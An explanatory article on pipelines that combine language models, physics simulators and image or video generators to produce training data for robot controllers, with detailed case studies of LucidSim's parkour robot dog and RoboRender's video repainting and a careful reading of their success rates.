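# Combining generative models, simulators and learned controllers to train robots

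## What are the parts of such a pipeline, and why are they combined?

In robot learning, a program called a controller, or policy, learns how to move a robot from examples or practice instead of following motions written by an engineer. Controllers need a great deal of data, but little of it exists. One response is to generate the data with other AI systems and simulators. A language model creates scenes, a physics simulator computes the motion in them, an image or video generator makes them look realistic, and the controller trains on the result. A chain like this, in which the output of one AI system or simulator becomes the input of another, is a composed pipeline.

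### The shortage of robot data

Language models train on text that people had already written for other purposes. Robotics has no comparable stock of data. One way to collect it is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer logs the cameras and the joints. The largest open collection of teleoperation data, ABC-130K, holds 3,553 hours (148 days of continuous playback) in 134,806 episodes of 195 tasks, according to *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026). *RoboAtom* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 public and internal sources, kept the tasks with repeated demonstrations, and still had only about 9,375 hours on real robots and 7,508 in simulation, which is less than two years in total.

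*How to Train Your Robot*, from Construction Physics, puts the training text of the biggest current language models at tens of trillions of tokens, the word fragments that such models process. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, the Berkeley roboticist Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a large vision-language model, a language model that also takes pictures as input. By Goldberg's measure, ABC-130K is smaller by a factor of roughly 250,000. The comparison is crude, since an hour of reading and an hour of arm movement do not carry the same information, and nobody has established how many hours a general-purpose robot would need. But even if the ratio is too high by a factor of one hundred, ABC-130K would still be more than two thousand times smaller.

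Video of people is far more plentiful. NVIDIA has released an open dataset of 100,000 hours filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), the company's own announcement, lists it among the training data for its latest robot model. But robot data must pair video with the commands sent to the motors, as Goldberg explains. Footage of a hand opening a drawer contains no motor commands, and recovering precise finger and object motion from flat images is itself hard.

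### The controller and how it learns

When a robot arm opens a drawer, its controller receives camera images and joint readings and returns motor commands. In the models of Allshire and colleagues, the input is three small images, one from above and one from each of two grippers, plus 14 numbers for the state of the joints. The output is a list of target joint positions for the next 30 steps, or one second of movement. Some controllers start out as vision-language models and so already encode something about what a drawer is, but they still have to learn from robot data how hard to pull one that sticks.

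A controller can learn by imitation. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the controller predicts the human operator's next action at a given moment in a recorded demonstration, then adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. This works only for situations the demonstrations cover, so the shortage of demonstrations limits what the controller can learn.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The controller tries something, a reward function scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But an arm moving at random in front of a closed drawer may never pull the handle, so there is no success to reinforce. Developers can also reward partial progress, such as touching the handle, gripping it, and moving the drawer a little, but this takes labour and transfers poorly to other tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017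 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to hammer a nail. The hand did not learn the task when it was rewarded only for finishing it. With rewards for partial progress, it learned after 50 hours of training, but its grip was awkward. When it started from 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and with better technique.

Developers also combine imitation and practice in the teacher-student method. A program inside a simulator can read exactly where the drawer is and how far it has opened, so developers first train a teacher controller through practice with this information. A student controller then learns to imitate the teacher using only the camera images and joint readings that a real robot would have.

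Researchers usually measure how well such a pipeline works by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. The rate depends heavily on what counts as completion. Allshire and colleagues ran 50 trials per task, and on turning mugs the right way up, one of their controllers scored 2% by the strict criterion and 35% when partial progress counted. With only 50 trials, chance alone can also shift the measured rate by about 14 percentage points in either direction if the true rate is one half. The same announcement can include both looser and stricter measures. Docca writes that NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model completed 40 of 50 tasks "at least once" without task-specific demonstrations, a much weaker claim than the 71% average success the model reached after one demonstration per task.

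### The physics simulator and the gap to reality

A physics simulator, such as MuJoCo or NVIDIA's Newton, uses written equations to compute how bodies move and collide. For the drawer, it uses the masses, the friction in the rails and the forces from the robot's motors to calculate where everything will be a few thousandths of a second later, then repeats the calculation. Every simulated image therefore comes with the exact motor commands, which videos of people lack. It is also easy to produce large amounts of simulated experience. Construction Physics reports that OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube on the equivalent of 13,000 years of it.

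The simulator lacks accuracy where manipulation needs it most. Goldberg points to changing contacts between edges and surfaces, slight deformations of material, and friction that depends on microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a gripper drop a glass. In their survey *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) add that simulators simplify their physics to keep the computation feasible, which shows most with soft objects, and that somebody has to build every simulated object, which is expensive. However, according to Docca, Newton now lets NVIDIA's training software model cables and cloth.

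The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a controller trained in simulation runs on a real robot. The gap is small for walking. The humanoid maker Figure reported in March 2025 that a virtual copy of its robot had practised walking over millions of attempts, and that the physical robot walked when it ran the resulting controller. This is an example of zero-shot transfer, which means running a simulation-trained controller on a real robot without any real-world training data for the task. The gap is wider for opening drawers, and wider still for folding laundry.

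Domain randomization is the standard remedy. Since the developer does not know the friction of the real drawer, the simulator picks a new random value for every attempt, and does the same for masses, lighting, surface textures or camera positions. Training looks for the controller π that maximises the average of J(π, ξ), the reward it collects under a list of simulator settings ξ, over random draws of ξ. A controller that does well across the whole range of settings should also work in the real world, provided the real values fall within that range. OpenAI kept widening the range as its robot hand improved, because modelling the physics accurately was too difficult.

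The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has since taken the method much further for manipulation. Its researchers generated 5,704 hours of simulated movement across 94,200 different environments, Understanding AI reports, and the resulting controller completed several tasks with rigid objects on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. They did not attempt insertion, cloth or food, which their paper names as open problems. Another limit of randomization is that it can only vary what the developer has built, so changing the colour of a drawer, for example, does not produce a kitchen around it.

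### Generators, language models and learned worlds

Image and video generators supply appearance. Most current ones are diffusion models. During training, a program mixes random noise into a real image in many small steps until little but noise remains. Each step is x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε, where ε is fresh noise and β_t sets how much of it step t adds. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in these corrupted images. To produce a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise bit by bit, while a text prompt ("an old oak drawer, half open, morning light") steers the result. This steering is called conditioning, and its inputs can also include a depth map, which gives the distance of each point from the camera, or a mask that marks where the drawer is.

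An image or video generator can produce any number of kitchen scenes, but it outputs only pixels, without motor commands. Nothing guarantees that a drawer will keep its shape or that its handle will be within a gripper's reach.

A language model adds another kind of variety. It can list the rooms where drawers are found and what the drawers contain, write prompts for the image generator, or write the code that sets up a scene in the simulator. According to Docca, the company MicroAGI already has AI agents build and calibrate the simulated environments in which a robot arm learns to swap Ethernet cables. But language is poorly suited to describing the motion itself. For example, Mei and colleagues say that no concise description captures all the points of contact when a gripper touches a cloth.

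A video world model is a learned model that predicts future images of a scene from an instruction or from robot actions. It can replace part of a simulator without using the simulator's equations. NVIDIA's DreamDojo, released in February 2026, takes motor commands and generates the images that should follow, at 10 frames a second for more than a minute (The Decoder, *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*). Its developers first trained it on 44,000 hours of human video. That video has no motor commands, so the model relies on "latent actions", which are compact codes inferred from changes between images. A second round of training adapts the model to a particular robot's hardware.

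A video model doesn't need anyone to build the drawer by hand, and it can depict soft objects that a physics engine can't handle. But it has learned what scenes tend to look like and isn't bound by explicit physical laws. Mei and colleagues report that video models still make objects appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways, and that they follow instructions less well as the video gets longer. A simulator may give a drawer the wrong friction, but the drawer won't vanish or turn into something else.

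### From parts to pipelines

The parts are combined because each lacks something that another provides. The simulator provides motion and motor commands, but its surfaces are plain and its stock of scenes is limited. The generator provides richer surfaces but no motor commands, and the language model can propose scenes but doesn't simulate their physics.

Computer scientists call a wider class of such combinations compound AI systems. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines a compound AI system as one that handles an AI task through several interacting components, which may be models, search tools or other programs. Composed pipelines for robot training fit this definition. They fit less well under the definition in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), which writes a compound system as f(L, C, D),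 where L is a set of language models, C the other components and D the design that connects them. Some composed pipelines, such as a simulator joined to an image generator, have no language model at their core.

Nearly all of Zaharia and colleagues' examples are systems that answer a user at run time, such as a chatbot that searches the web before it replies. In robotics, the AI agents that call GR00T 2 to carry out one skill after another also work at run time. A pipeline that produces training data does its work beforehand. When the robot acts, only the controller runs, without the language model, simulator or generator. The generator can therefore take several seconds to produce an image during training, whereas the controller has to keep up with a moving arm. A flaw in the training data is also harder to notice than a chatbot's wrong answer, which the user can read. The flaw affects the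 controller's parameters and may show up only months later, for example as a clumsy grip.

In 2016 Google was running an "arm farm", a room of real robot arms that practised grasping on their own. OpenAI's cube-solving hand followed in 2019. In 2024 the term "compound AI system" came into use, and LucidSim used generated images to train a four-legged robot. DreamDojo appeared in February 2026 and ABC-130K in June. In November 2026 NVIDIA introduced a version of Isaac Lab, its open robot-learning software, in which AI agents can set up the training environments. It also introduced tools that turn human video into simulated demonstrations.

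Developers have linked the parts in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What passes along the chain | The drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator to generator | The simulator computes the motion and hands depth maps or masks to a generator, which adds realistic surfaces. | A grey box on rails becomes an oak drawer in a lit kitchen. The motor commands still come from the simulator. |
| Generator to action labels | A video generator produces footage of a robot at work. An inverse dynamics model, which infers from two images the action that led from one to the other, supplies the commands. | An invented film of an arm opening a drawer becomes a demonstration to imitate. |
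| Language model to simulator | The language model writes scenes, tasks or reward functions as code, and the simulator runs them. | The code describes a desk with a sticking drawer and awards points for each centimetre of opening. |
| Controller inside a learned world model | The controller sends actions to a video world model, which returns the predicted images. | The controller practises on a drawer that exists only as predicted video. |

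Each arrangement has the weaknesses of whichever part determines the motion. If the simulator uses the wrong friction for a drawer's rails, a generator that gives the drawer an oak finish does not correct the error. If a generated video shows the drawer sliding open before the gripper touches it, the inverse dynamics model will still assign a motor command to that movement, and the controller will learn from it. Passing simulator output to a generator is the most conservative of the four arrangements, because the simulator's equations still determine the movement and the generator changes only what the camera records.

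## How did generated images teach a robot dog to climb and jump?

In November 2024 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented LucidSim, a pipeline that combines a language model, a physics simulator and an image generator. The team used it to train a four-legged robot to climb stairs, jump hurdles and follow objects using an ordinary colour camera, without training the controller on any real images. *Learning Visual Parkour from Generated Images* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline and compares the resulting controller with others trained in different ways. Later systems have gone further than this early demonstration, but its parts are simple enough to follow one at a time.

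### Why the robot needed colour images

A robot doing parkour has to see an obstacle before reaching it. In *Robot Parkour Learning*, Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested a blind controller, which had only the robot's joint and body readings, on simulated obstacles. It never climbed onto a high obstacle or leapt a gap. Their controller with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point instead of its colour, succeeded in 86% of the climbs and 80% of the leaps.

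Depth images suit simulation because they contain no textures, shadows or paint. Zhuang and colleagues made simulated and real depth images look alike by adding noise to the simulated ones and smoothing the real ones. Designers of legged robots still often prefer such geometric sensing to colour images, according to the review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026). But a depth camera misses things with no shape of their own. *GaussGym* (Escontrela, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) gives crosswalks and puddles as examples. In its simulated test, a controller with colour images learned to walk around a yellow patch on the floor where it lost points, but a depth-only controller did not.

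Yu and colleagues consider it too expensive to build enough realistic scenery for colour images by hand, so LucidSim uses an image generator instead. Its developers call it the first reported case of parkour with a colour camera, but Jenkins had already run a colour-image controller on real parkour obstacles, as described in the May 2024 MIT thesis *Learning Sim-to-Real Robot Parkour from RGB Images*. LucidSim was therefore at most the first to do this with generated training images.

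### From a text prompt to seven frames

The process starts with a "meta-prompt", which instructs ChatGPT to write prompts for the image generator. The meta-prompt lists the kinds of weather, time of day, lighting and place the researchers want, and specifies a structured format that a program can read. ChatGPT returns 20 to 30 prompts at a time, and each task needs about 1,000. In Tech Brew's *AI visuals can help train smarter robots, MIT research says* (2024), Yang says that a collection of scenes, such as Chinese alleys, takes only four or five meta-prompts. The researchers generate a few images, check them, and reword the meta-prompt until the images are reasonable, without editing individual prompts.

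Each prompt describes the obstacle and the background separately. One prompt for the hurdle task describes a ceramic box with colourful patterns in front of a patchy lawn and red-brick buildings.

Meanwhile, the simulator, MuJoCo, moves the robot across a plain terrain of steps or boxes. It renders a depth map from the robot's current viewpoint, along with masks for the obstacle and the background, and these go to the image generator, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. The masks confine each description to its own region, so that the ceramic pattern appears on the hurdle and not on the lawn. An add-on network called ControlNet makes the generated image follow the layout in the depth map, so the realistic picture has a hurdle where the simulator has one.

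The developers can set how strongly the depth map constrains the picture. If the constraint is weak, the generator departs from the simulated terrain. It might draw the edge of a step several centimetres from where the simulated foot will land, and the controller would then learn to lift the robot's leg at the wrong moment. A very strong constraint keeps the edge in place, but the pictures lose texture and detail and begin to look alike. Yu and colleagues chose a value in between. They illustrate the trade-off with sample images but give no success rates for the different settings, so it is unclear how much geometric error the controller could have tolerated.

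This trade-off is also why the pipeline includes a language model. According to MIT News' *Can robots learn from machine dreams?*, the team noticed that under tight control the same prompt kept producing similar images, so it used ChatGPT to get more varied prompts. These prompts restore some of the variety that the conditioning removes.

The robot needs more than one picture to jump a hurdle, because it has to judge how fast the hurdle is approaching. LucidSim therefore turns each generated picture into a short clip with a method called Dreams In Motion. The method relies on optical flow, the distance and direction that each pixel moves between two frames. The simulator already has the shape of the scene and the movement of the camera, so the flow can be computed from geometry instead of estimated, as an ordinary video program would have to do. In the standard calculation, a pixel u at depth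 d corresponds to the point X = d·K⁻¹u in space, where K describes the camera's optics. After the camera has rotated by R and shifted by t, the same point appears at u′ ∼ K(RX + t). LucidSim moves the pixels this way to make the next six frames from one generated picture. It then generates a new picture with a new appearance and starts again, so a staircase can change from brick to pebbled concrete in the middle of a climb.

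Yu and colleagues tested whether the warping affected what the robot learned. They trained one controller on warped frames and another on frames that the generator had produced one by one, then tested both on hurdles in three simulated scenes. The two performed about equally well, and warping was 6.5 times faster. The flicker between independently generated frames apparently did no harm, although the researchers ran this comparison only on hurdles. Escontrela and colleagues report that even with warping, the system produces only about three frames per second. Later pipelines generate whole video clips instead of warping a still.

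### How the teacher corrects the student

The generated images still lack the correct motor commands. A teacher controller supplies these, and here it reads the height of the surrounding terrain directly from the simulator. LucidSim's developers trained the teacher using the procedure from *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* (Cheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The main reward is min(⟨v, d⟩, v_cmd), where v is the robot's velocity, d is the direction to the next waypoint, and v_cmd is the desired speed. The teacher therefore earns more the faster it approaches the waypoint, up to the desired speed. Cheng and colleagues found that robots trained on this reward alone stepped close to the edges of obstacles to save energy, so they added a penalty for placing a foot within 5 centimetres of an edge.

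In LucidSim, the image generator replaces domain randomization only for appearance. The teacher's training still randomizes the physics. The simulator varies the ground's friction, adds up to 3 kilograms to the robot's body, and sets the motors anywhere from 80% to 120% of their normal strength.

The student is a small neural network that runs on the robot's own computer 50 times a second and takes in the last seven frames, which cover 140 milliseconds. That is too short for jumping a wide gap, which would need a memory of about 400 milliseconds, and wide gaps are not among the tasks.

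The student's training begins with behaviour cloning. The developers record runs by the teacher and by half-trained versions of it, add generated images, and train the student to predict what the finished teacher would do at each moment. The student performs poorly after this stage. Such failures often happen because the recordings mainly cover situations that a competent robot gets into. If the student reaches a hurdle half a step late, it may have no example of how to recover, and its next mistake takes it even further from the situations it was trained on.

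DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, addresses this problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced the method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The student acts on its own, mistakes included, and for every situation it gets into, the teacher supplies the action the teacher would have taken. The developers add these corrected examples to all the earlier data, retrain the student, and repeat. The training data gradually shift towards the situations the student will meet when it acts (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

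A formula from a later robot project, *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025), helps show how this differs from plain behaviour cloning. *VIRAL* trains its student to minimise the average of ‖π_teacher − π_student‖², the squared difference between the teacher's action and the student's. A share α of the situations in that average comes from the teacher's runs, and 1 − α from the student's own. If α is 1, this is behaviour cloning. As α falls, the student trains more on situations that its own actions led to. The teacher supplies the correct action whatever the value of α.

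LucidSim goes through three rounds of DAgger, each with 1,000 runs of up to 600 time steps. That makes at most 1.8 million frames, and the generator has to produce one in seven of them, or about 257,000. The student's next action depends on the image it receives, so these images have to be generated during the run, which makes generation speed very important. Images for the teacher's runs can be generated afterward, since the teacher doesn't use them. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the student's final performance to these three rounds.

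### The figures of 15% and 88%

Press coverage of LucidSim often cites two success rates, 15% and 88%. The experiment involved no human experts, but Assembly's *‘Machine Dreams’ Help MIT Engineers Teach Robot Dog New Tricks* attributes the 15% to robots "taught by human experts" and the 88% to robots trained in machine-generated environments. Tech Brew also describes the alternative as imitating human experts.

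MIT News reports that robots that learned from an "expert teacher" succeeded 15% of the time, and that quadrupling the teacher's data barely helped. When the robots collected their own data, doubling the amount raised the success rate to 88%. The expert teacher is the simulated controller with the terrain data. Yang says in the Assembly article that the robot's controller derives from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, an expert is whatever supplies the correct actions. Ross and colleagues used a human player as the expert for a racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros.

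The two figures therefore compare behaviour cloning with DAgger. In both cases, the same teacher supplied the actions and LucidSim's generator supplied the images. The difference was whether the teacher or the student controlled the robot while the program collected the data. The figures do not measure the value of generated images or compare simulation with human instruction.

Neither number appears in the text of the paper. Yu and colleagues chart the comparison for hurdles and stairs, with 1,000 to 4,000 runs of training data, which agrees with MIT's "quadrupling". They write that the gains from extra teacher data soon levelled off, and that the student without DAgger made hardly any progress on hurdles. MIT's account is consistent with this, although it does not name the task. The chart shows the share of goals reached, a measure the researchers otherwise use for simulated tests, so neither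 figure should be read as a success rate on the real robot. DAgger also improved the controller trained with domain randomization, so its benefit does not depend on generated images.

### Tests on the real robot

The real-robot tests are a better measure of what the generated images contributed. Yu and colleagues ran three controllers on a Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog. The first was LucidSim's, which used a cheap webcam. For the second, they kept the colour images but replaced the generator with domain randomization, which gave the terrain random colours, simple patterns such as checks and gradients, and random lighting. The third used a depth camera. All three learned from the same kind of teacher.

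| Task | Trials | LucidSim | Domain randomization | Depth camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an orange cone | 20 | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Follow a soccer ball | 20 | 85% | 35% | 65% |
| Dark hurdle | 15 | 86.7% | 26.7% | 86.7% |
| Light hurdles | 15 | 73.3% | 40% | 80% |
| Stairs | 10 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

LucidSim beat domain randomization on every task, succeeding in 71 of 80 trials overall, compared with 36 for domain randomization. The controller trained on random patterns could find an orange cone by its colour but had trouble recognising the soccer ball, and it often ran straight into hurdles and stairs. LucidSim's controller also followed balls in colours other than black and white, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the variety of the generated images.

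The result is much closer against the depth camera. The depth controller tied with LucidSim on the dark hurdle and the stairs and won on the light hurdles by one run out of 15, which could easily be chance with so few trials. LucidSim did better at following the cone and the ball. The depth controller succeeded in 64 of its 80 runs overall. Training on generated images therefore let a cheap colour camera match a depth camera on obstacles, but not outperform it.

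The developers had to limit the depth controller's view to two metres, because with a longer view it was confused by chairs, walls and railings that the bare training terrain did not contain. In two of three simulated hurdle scenes, the limit raised its score from about 55% to about 84%. This fix would not work for a task that involves distant objects. LucidSim's controller did not need the limit, because it had trained with many kinds of generated backgrounds.

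### Tests in scanned scenes

Yu and colleagues also tested the controllers in simulated copies of real places. They rebuilt each place from about 500 pairs of colour and depth images using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and can show it from any angle. Each of the four tasks had three scenes, with 50 trials per scene, and the score was the share of goals that the robot reached.

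Domain randomization outperformed LucidSim in three of the twelve scenes: 97.3% against 88.7% when following a ball on a lawn, 95.5% against 87.0% on brick stairs, and 81.5% against 81.0% on concrete stairs. LucidSim was far ahead on hurdles, with 91% to 97% against domain randomization's 44% to 57%. The researchers suggest that stairs are more forgiving because the robot can repeat the same gait to the top once it has recognised the first step, whereas a hurdle requires a jump at the right moment.

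The depth controller with the shortened view did even better in these scenes. It scored higher than LucidSim in nine of the twelve, losing only on hurdles. On the real robot, the pattern was almost the opposite. LucidSim was better at following objects, while the depth controller was level or slightly ahead on hurdles. Simulated and real results also differed on stairs. LucidSim and domain randomization averaged 84% and 83% in simulation, but on real stairs LucidSim succeeded ten times out of ten and domain randomization five.

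Yu and colleagues do not explain these reversals. The scoring may account for part of the difference, since a robot that gets halfway up the simulated stairs still gets credit for half the goals. The sensors may also matter, because a simulated depth camera can be perfect, while Cheng and colleagues describe the real one on their robot as slow, jittery and prone to artifacts. Even though the scenes were photorealistic, the simulated tests would have been a poor way to choose which controller to put on the robot.

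### What later systems changed

LucidSim varied only the appearance of its generated worlds. The researchers deliberately kept the terrain's geometry fixed, using simple shapes from earlier projects. GaussGym, released in October 2025, can vary the geometry too. It reconstructs both the appearance and the solid surfaces of a place from phone scans, existing collections of scanned scenes or clips from Google's video generator Veo. The generator runs once, before training, instead of producing new images while the robot practises, so GaussGym can simulate 4,096 robots at once on a single graphics card, at more than 100,000 steps per second in total. Escontrela and colleagues also took a controller trained in GaussGym and ran it on real stairs without further training, but they present this only as a proof of concept.

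VIRAL, from November 2025, trained a humanoid robot on colour images without an image generator, which raises the question of whether LucidSim needed one. It kept the teacher, the student and DAgger, and relied on domain randomization on a much larger scale, varying materials, lighting, camera position, image quality and camera delay. Training the student took 64 graphics processors. The robot walked between two tables, put down one object and picked up another, and succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive real-world trials. This time the robot was compared with a human expert, who had more than 1,000 hours of practice at steering it. The expert succeeded every time but took slightly longer per cycle.

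VIRAL shows that domain randomization can work far better than it did in the 2024 comparison. Its task is different from parkour, though, so it does not prove that better randomization would have got LucidSim's robot dog over the hurdles. The choice of what to randomize also makes a large difference. In the humanoid project *VLK* (2026), a controller trained without visual randomization succeeded in 41% of simulated walking tests. Success rose to 48% when only the camera was varied, 87% when only the lighting was varied, and 90% when both were. LucidSim did much better than random colours and checks, but those are just one fairly basic form of randomization.

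## How is a simulated demonstration turned into realistic video?

LucidSim generated still images and warped each one into a few more frames, which is enough for jumping a hurdle. But a robot arm opening a fridge uses two or three cameras at once for many seconds, and the handle's position has to stay consistent across all the views. Several groups have therefore replaced the still-image generator with a video generator that repaints a whole recorded demonstration. *RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight real-robot tasks.

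### Keep the motion, replace the pixels

A demonstration is a series of pairs (o_t, a_t), where o_t is the camera image at time t and a_t is the motor command. A generator G changes the image but not the command, so each pair becomes (G(o_t), a_t). If the arm had to move four centimetres left to reach a grey handle, it has to make the same movement when the handle is brass. As in LucidSim, this works only if the generator leaves the handle where it was, so most of the engineering goes into keeping the geometry fixed while letting colours, materials and backgrounds vary.

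The idea is older than diffusion models. *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping* (Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues, 2017) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network alters images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. This system, GraspGAN, made simulated pictures of a robot arm over a bin look real and kept the simulator's record of each movement and whether the grasp succeeded. Without any labelled real grasps, the robot did about as well as one trained on 939,777 labelled real samples. However, it needed many unlabelled real images, as *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (2018) pointed out. That project did the reverse, training a network to turn varied images into plain, simulator-like ones so that the real camera's view would resemble the simulation.

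GANs of this kind mainly corrected noise, lighting and colour, while diffusion models could also add new objects. *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes ROSIE, a Google system that edited real recordings by inpainting, which fills a chosen region of an image according to a text prompt. ROSIE could replace a bag of crisps in the gripper with a polka-dot cloth and change the written instruction to match, while keeping the original motor commands. A robot retrained on old recordings into which ROSIE had painted a metal sink could put objects into a real sink. But a cloth does not crumple like a bag, so a grip recorded on the bag may not suit the cloth. *RoboTransfer* (2025) also criticises ROSIE for editing each frame separately, because objects can then change from one frame to the next.

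### How RoboRender makes a video

RoboRender starts in a simulator, with no human operator. A scripted planner picks a grasp from a precomputed library, checks that the arm can reach it without a collision, and carries out a fixed sequence of movements. The gripper pulls a drawer handle along a straight line and a fridge door handle along an arc. If the grip slips, the planner tries another grasp, and the program keeps only the runs that succeed. Huang and colleagues collected 10,000 runs this way, 1,000 or 2,000 per task, while varying the size of the objects, the height of the table, and the position of the robot and the external camera.

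The video generator takes three inputs. The first is a depth video from each camera, which fixes the shape and movement of everything in the scene. The second is a video of only the robot, cut out of the simulator's colour image with a mask; the generator never receives the rest of that image. Robots have plain surfaces that look much the same in simulation and in reality, so the cut-out can be used unchanged. The third is a text prompt, written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6, that describes the materials, lighting and background.

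The generator is an adapted version of Wan2.1, an open text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues trained it further on about 130,000 clips of real robots at work, from two open datasets, AgiBot-World and DROID. The clips lacked the prompts, masks and consistent depth videos that the generator needs, so two AI models estimated depth, a third masked the robot arm, and a fourth wrote a prompt describing the scene. The generator then learned to reproduce each real clip from these inputs. The researchers mixed depth estimates from both models during training so that the generator would not depend on the quirks of one. When the generator makes training data, it uses the simulator's exact depth instead of estimates.

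The generator compresses each camera view, stacks the views into one block and removes the noise from the whole block at once, so that a table has the same wood grain in the side camera's view as in the wrist camera's. A generator needs specific training to do this. When Huang and colleagues tried the same stacking with Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a more general generator from NVIDIA, its images became less realistic. Its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, rose from 42.8 to 57.1, compared with 25.7 for RoboRender.

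The generator handles 81 frames at a time, and most demonstrations are longer, so RoboRender generates the video in chunks, using the last frame of each chunk as input for the next. Any flaw in that frame carries over, so quality tends to fall as the video gets longer. In tests on 200 clips of 15 seconds, RoboRender's frames stayed closer to the real footage throughout than those of two competing generators.

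RoboRender can also add clutter that was never in the simulation. During training, the researchers blanked out large random patches of the depth video, so the generator learned to fill the gaps with something plausible. To make data, they deleted a patch of the simulated depth in all views and added an object to the prompt, and the generator painted the object into the gap. For some tasks, they removed two to five patches from the external view, covering 20% to 50% of the image. Because these objects exist only in the video, the planner couldn't steer around them. The controller can therefore learn from them to ignore clutter, but not to avoid hitting it.

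The original generator took 68.8 seconds to produce 81 frames from three cameras on one high-end graphics processor. A faster version, which removes the noise in 6 steps instead of 50, takes 4.29 seconds. Speed matters less for RoboRender than it did for LucidSim, because RoboRender's controller learns only by imitating the planner's finished runs and the videos can be made afterwards. Learning this way also means the controller gets no corrections for its own mistakes, and such corrections were the main source of LucidSim's performance.

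### Results on eight tasks

The controller was π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and returns motor commands. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on three versions of the same simulated runs: one with the simulator's own images, one with random textures and lighting, and one with RoboRender's videos. They then tested each of the three fine-tuned controllers ten times per task in a real office, where the objects, background and camera angle differed from those in the simulation.

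| Task | Raw simulation | Domain randomization | RoboRender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a mug | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Pick and place a bowl | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Pick and place an apple | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Pick and place an egg | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Open a fridge | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Open a drawer | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Drive to a table and pick up a radio | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Put the green marker in a bowl | 0% | 0% | 70% |
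| Average | 10% | 20% | 71% |

RoboRender succeeded in 57 of 80 attempts, compared with 16 for domain randomization and 8 for raw simulation. Ten attempts per task are too few to rank the methods on the mug or the egg, but chance cannot explain the overall gap. The difference is clearest for the fridge and the drawer, where the other two controllers never succeeded. Their handles had much the same texture as the doors, so the robot had to notice fine visual detail to find them.

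Some of RoboRender's advantage comes from clutter rather than realism. The researchers put random objects on the table for the pick-and-place tests, and only RoboRender's training data included such objects. When they cleared the table for the first four tasks, success rose from 20% to 48% with raw simulation, from about 33% to 70% with domain randomization, and from 68% to 80% with RoboRender. That left RoboRender only ten percentage points ahead of domain randomization, or four attempts out of 40. A fairer baseline would also have included extra objects in the simulator.

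The 10% success rate for raw simulation is also low compared with other projects' results. *KnowDemo* (2026) fine-tuned the same π0.5 model only on simulated demonstrations and reports success rates of 50% to 70% over 20 real trials per task. In *ARSTAG* (2026), a different type of controller trained on simulated data succeeded in 57.5% to 77.5% of real attempts, and a fine-tuned π0.5 reached 92.5% at grasping a brick. These numbers do not refute RoboRender's because the tasks and setups differ. For example, KnowDemo's robot had to push doors and close a drawer, which does not require finding a handle, and it often failed when the furniture was far from its simulated position. But the numbers do show that RoboRender's sevenfold improvement over raw simulation depends on a particularly weak starting point.

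### Which parts made the difference?

Huang and colleagues also replaced the video generator and left the simulated runs unchanged. With videos from Wan-Fun-Control, a general depth-to-video model, the robot opened neither the drawer nor the fridge in any attempt. With Cosmos-Transfer2.5, it opened the drawer in 30% of attempts and never the fridge. RoboRender's videos gave 90% and 70%. The researchers conclude that better video makes better controllers, which is plausible, but the generators differ in several ways at once. The other two cannot take the robot cut-out as input, so they had to draw the robot from a text description, and they generated each camera view separately. The test shows that the choice of generator matters a great deal without showing which feature of it does. (A later section explains how to read such swap tests.)

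How video quality is measured also matters. Cosmos-Transfer2.5 scored better than Wan-Fun-Control on overall realism, in line with the robot results. But Wan-Fun-Control scored much better when the researchers compared each generated frame with the real frame it was supposed to reproduce. Choosing a generator by that second measure would have favored Wan-Fun-Control, even though its controller never opened anything.

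In another test, the researchers avoided colour images altogether. They trained controllers on simulated depth, which needs no repainting.

| Robot and task | Depth only | RoboRender |
|---|---|---|
| Small arm, green marker | 30% | 70% |
| Fixed arm, pick and place | 25% | 68% |
| Mobile robot, radio | 10% | 70% |

This gap is much larger than in the LucidSim experiments, where a depth camera did as well as colour on obstacles. A hurdle is defined by its shape, but the marker task has three markers and only one is green. The depth controllers were also at a disadvantage because they had trained on the simulator's perfect depth, while the robots had no depth camera and relied on a separate model to estimate depth from colour images. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a good depth sensor would do.

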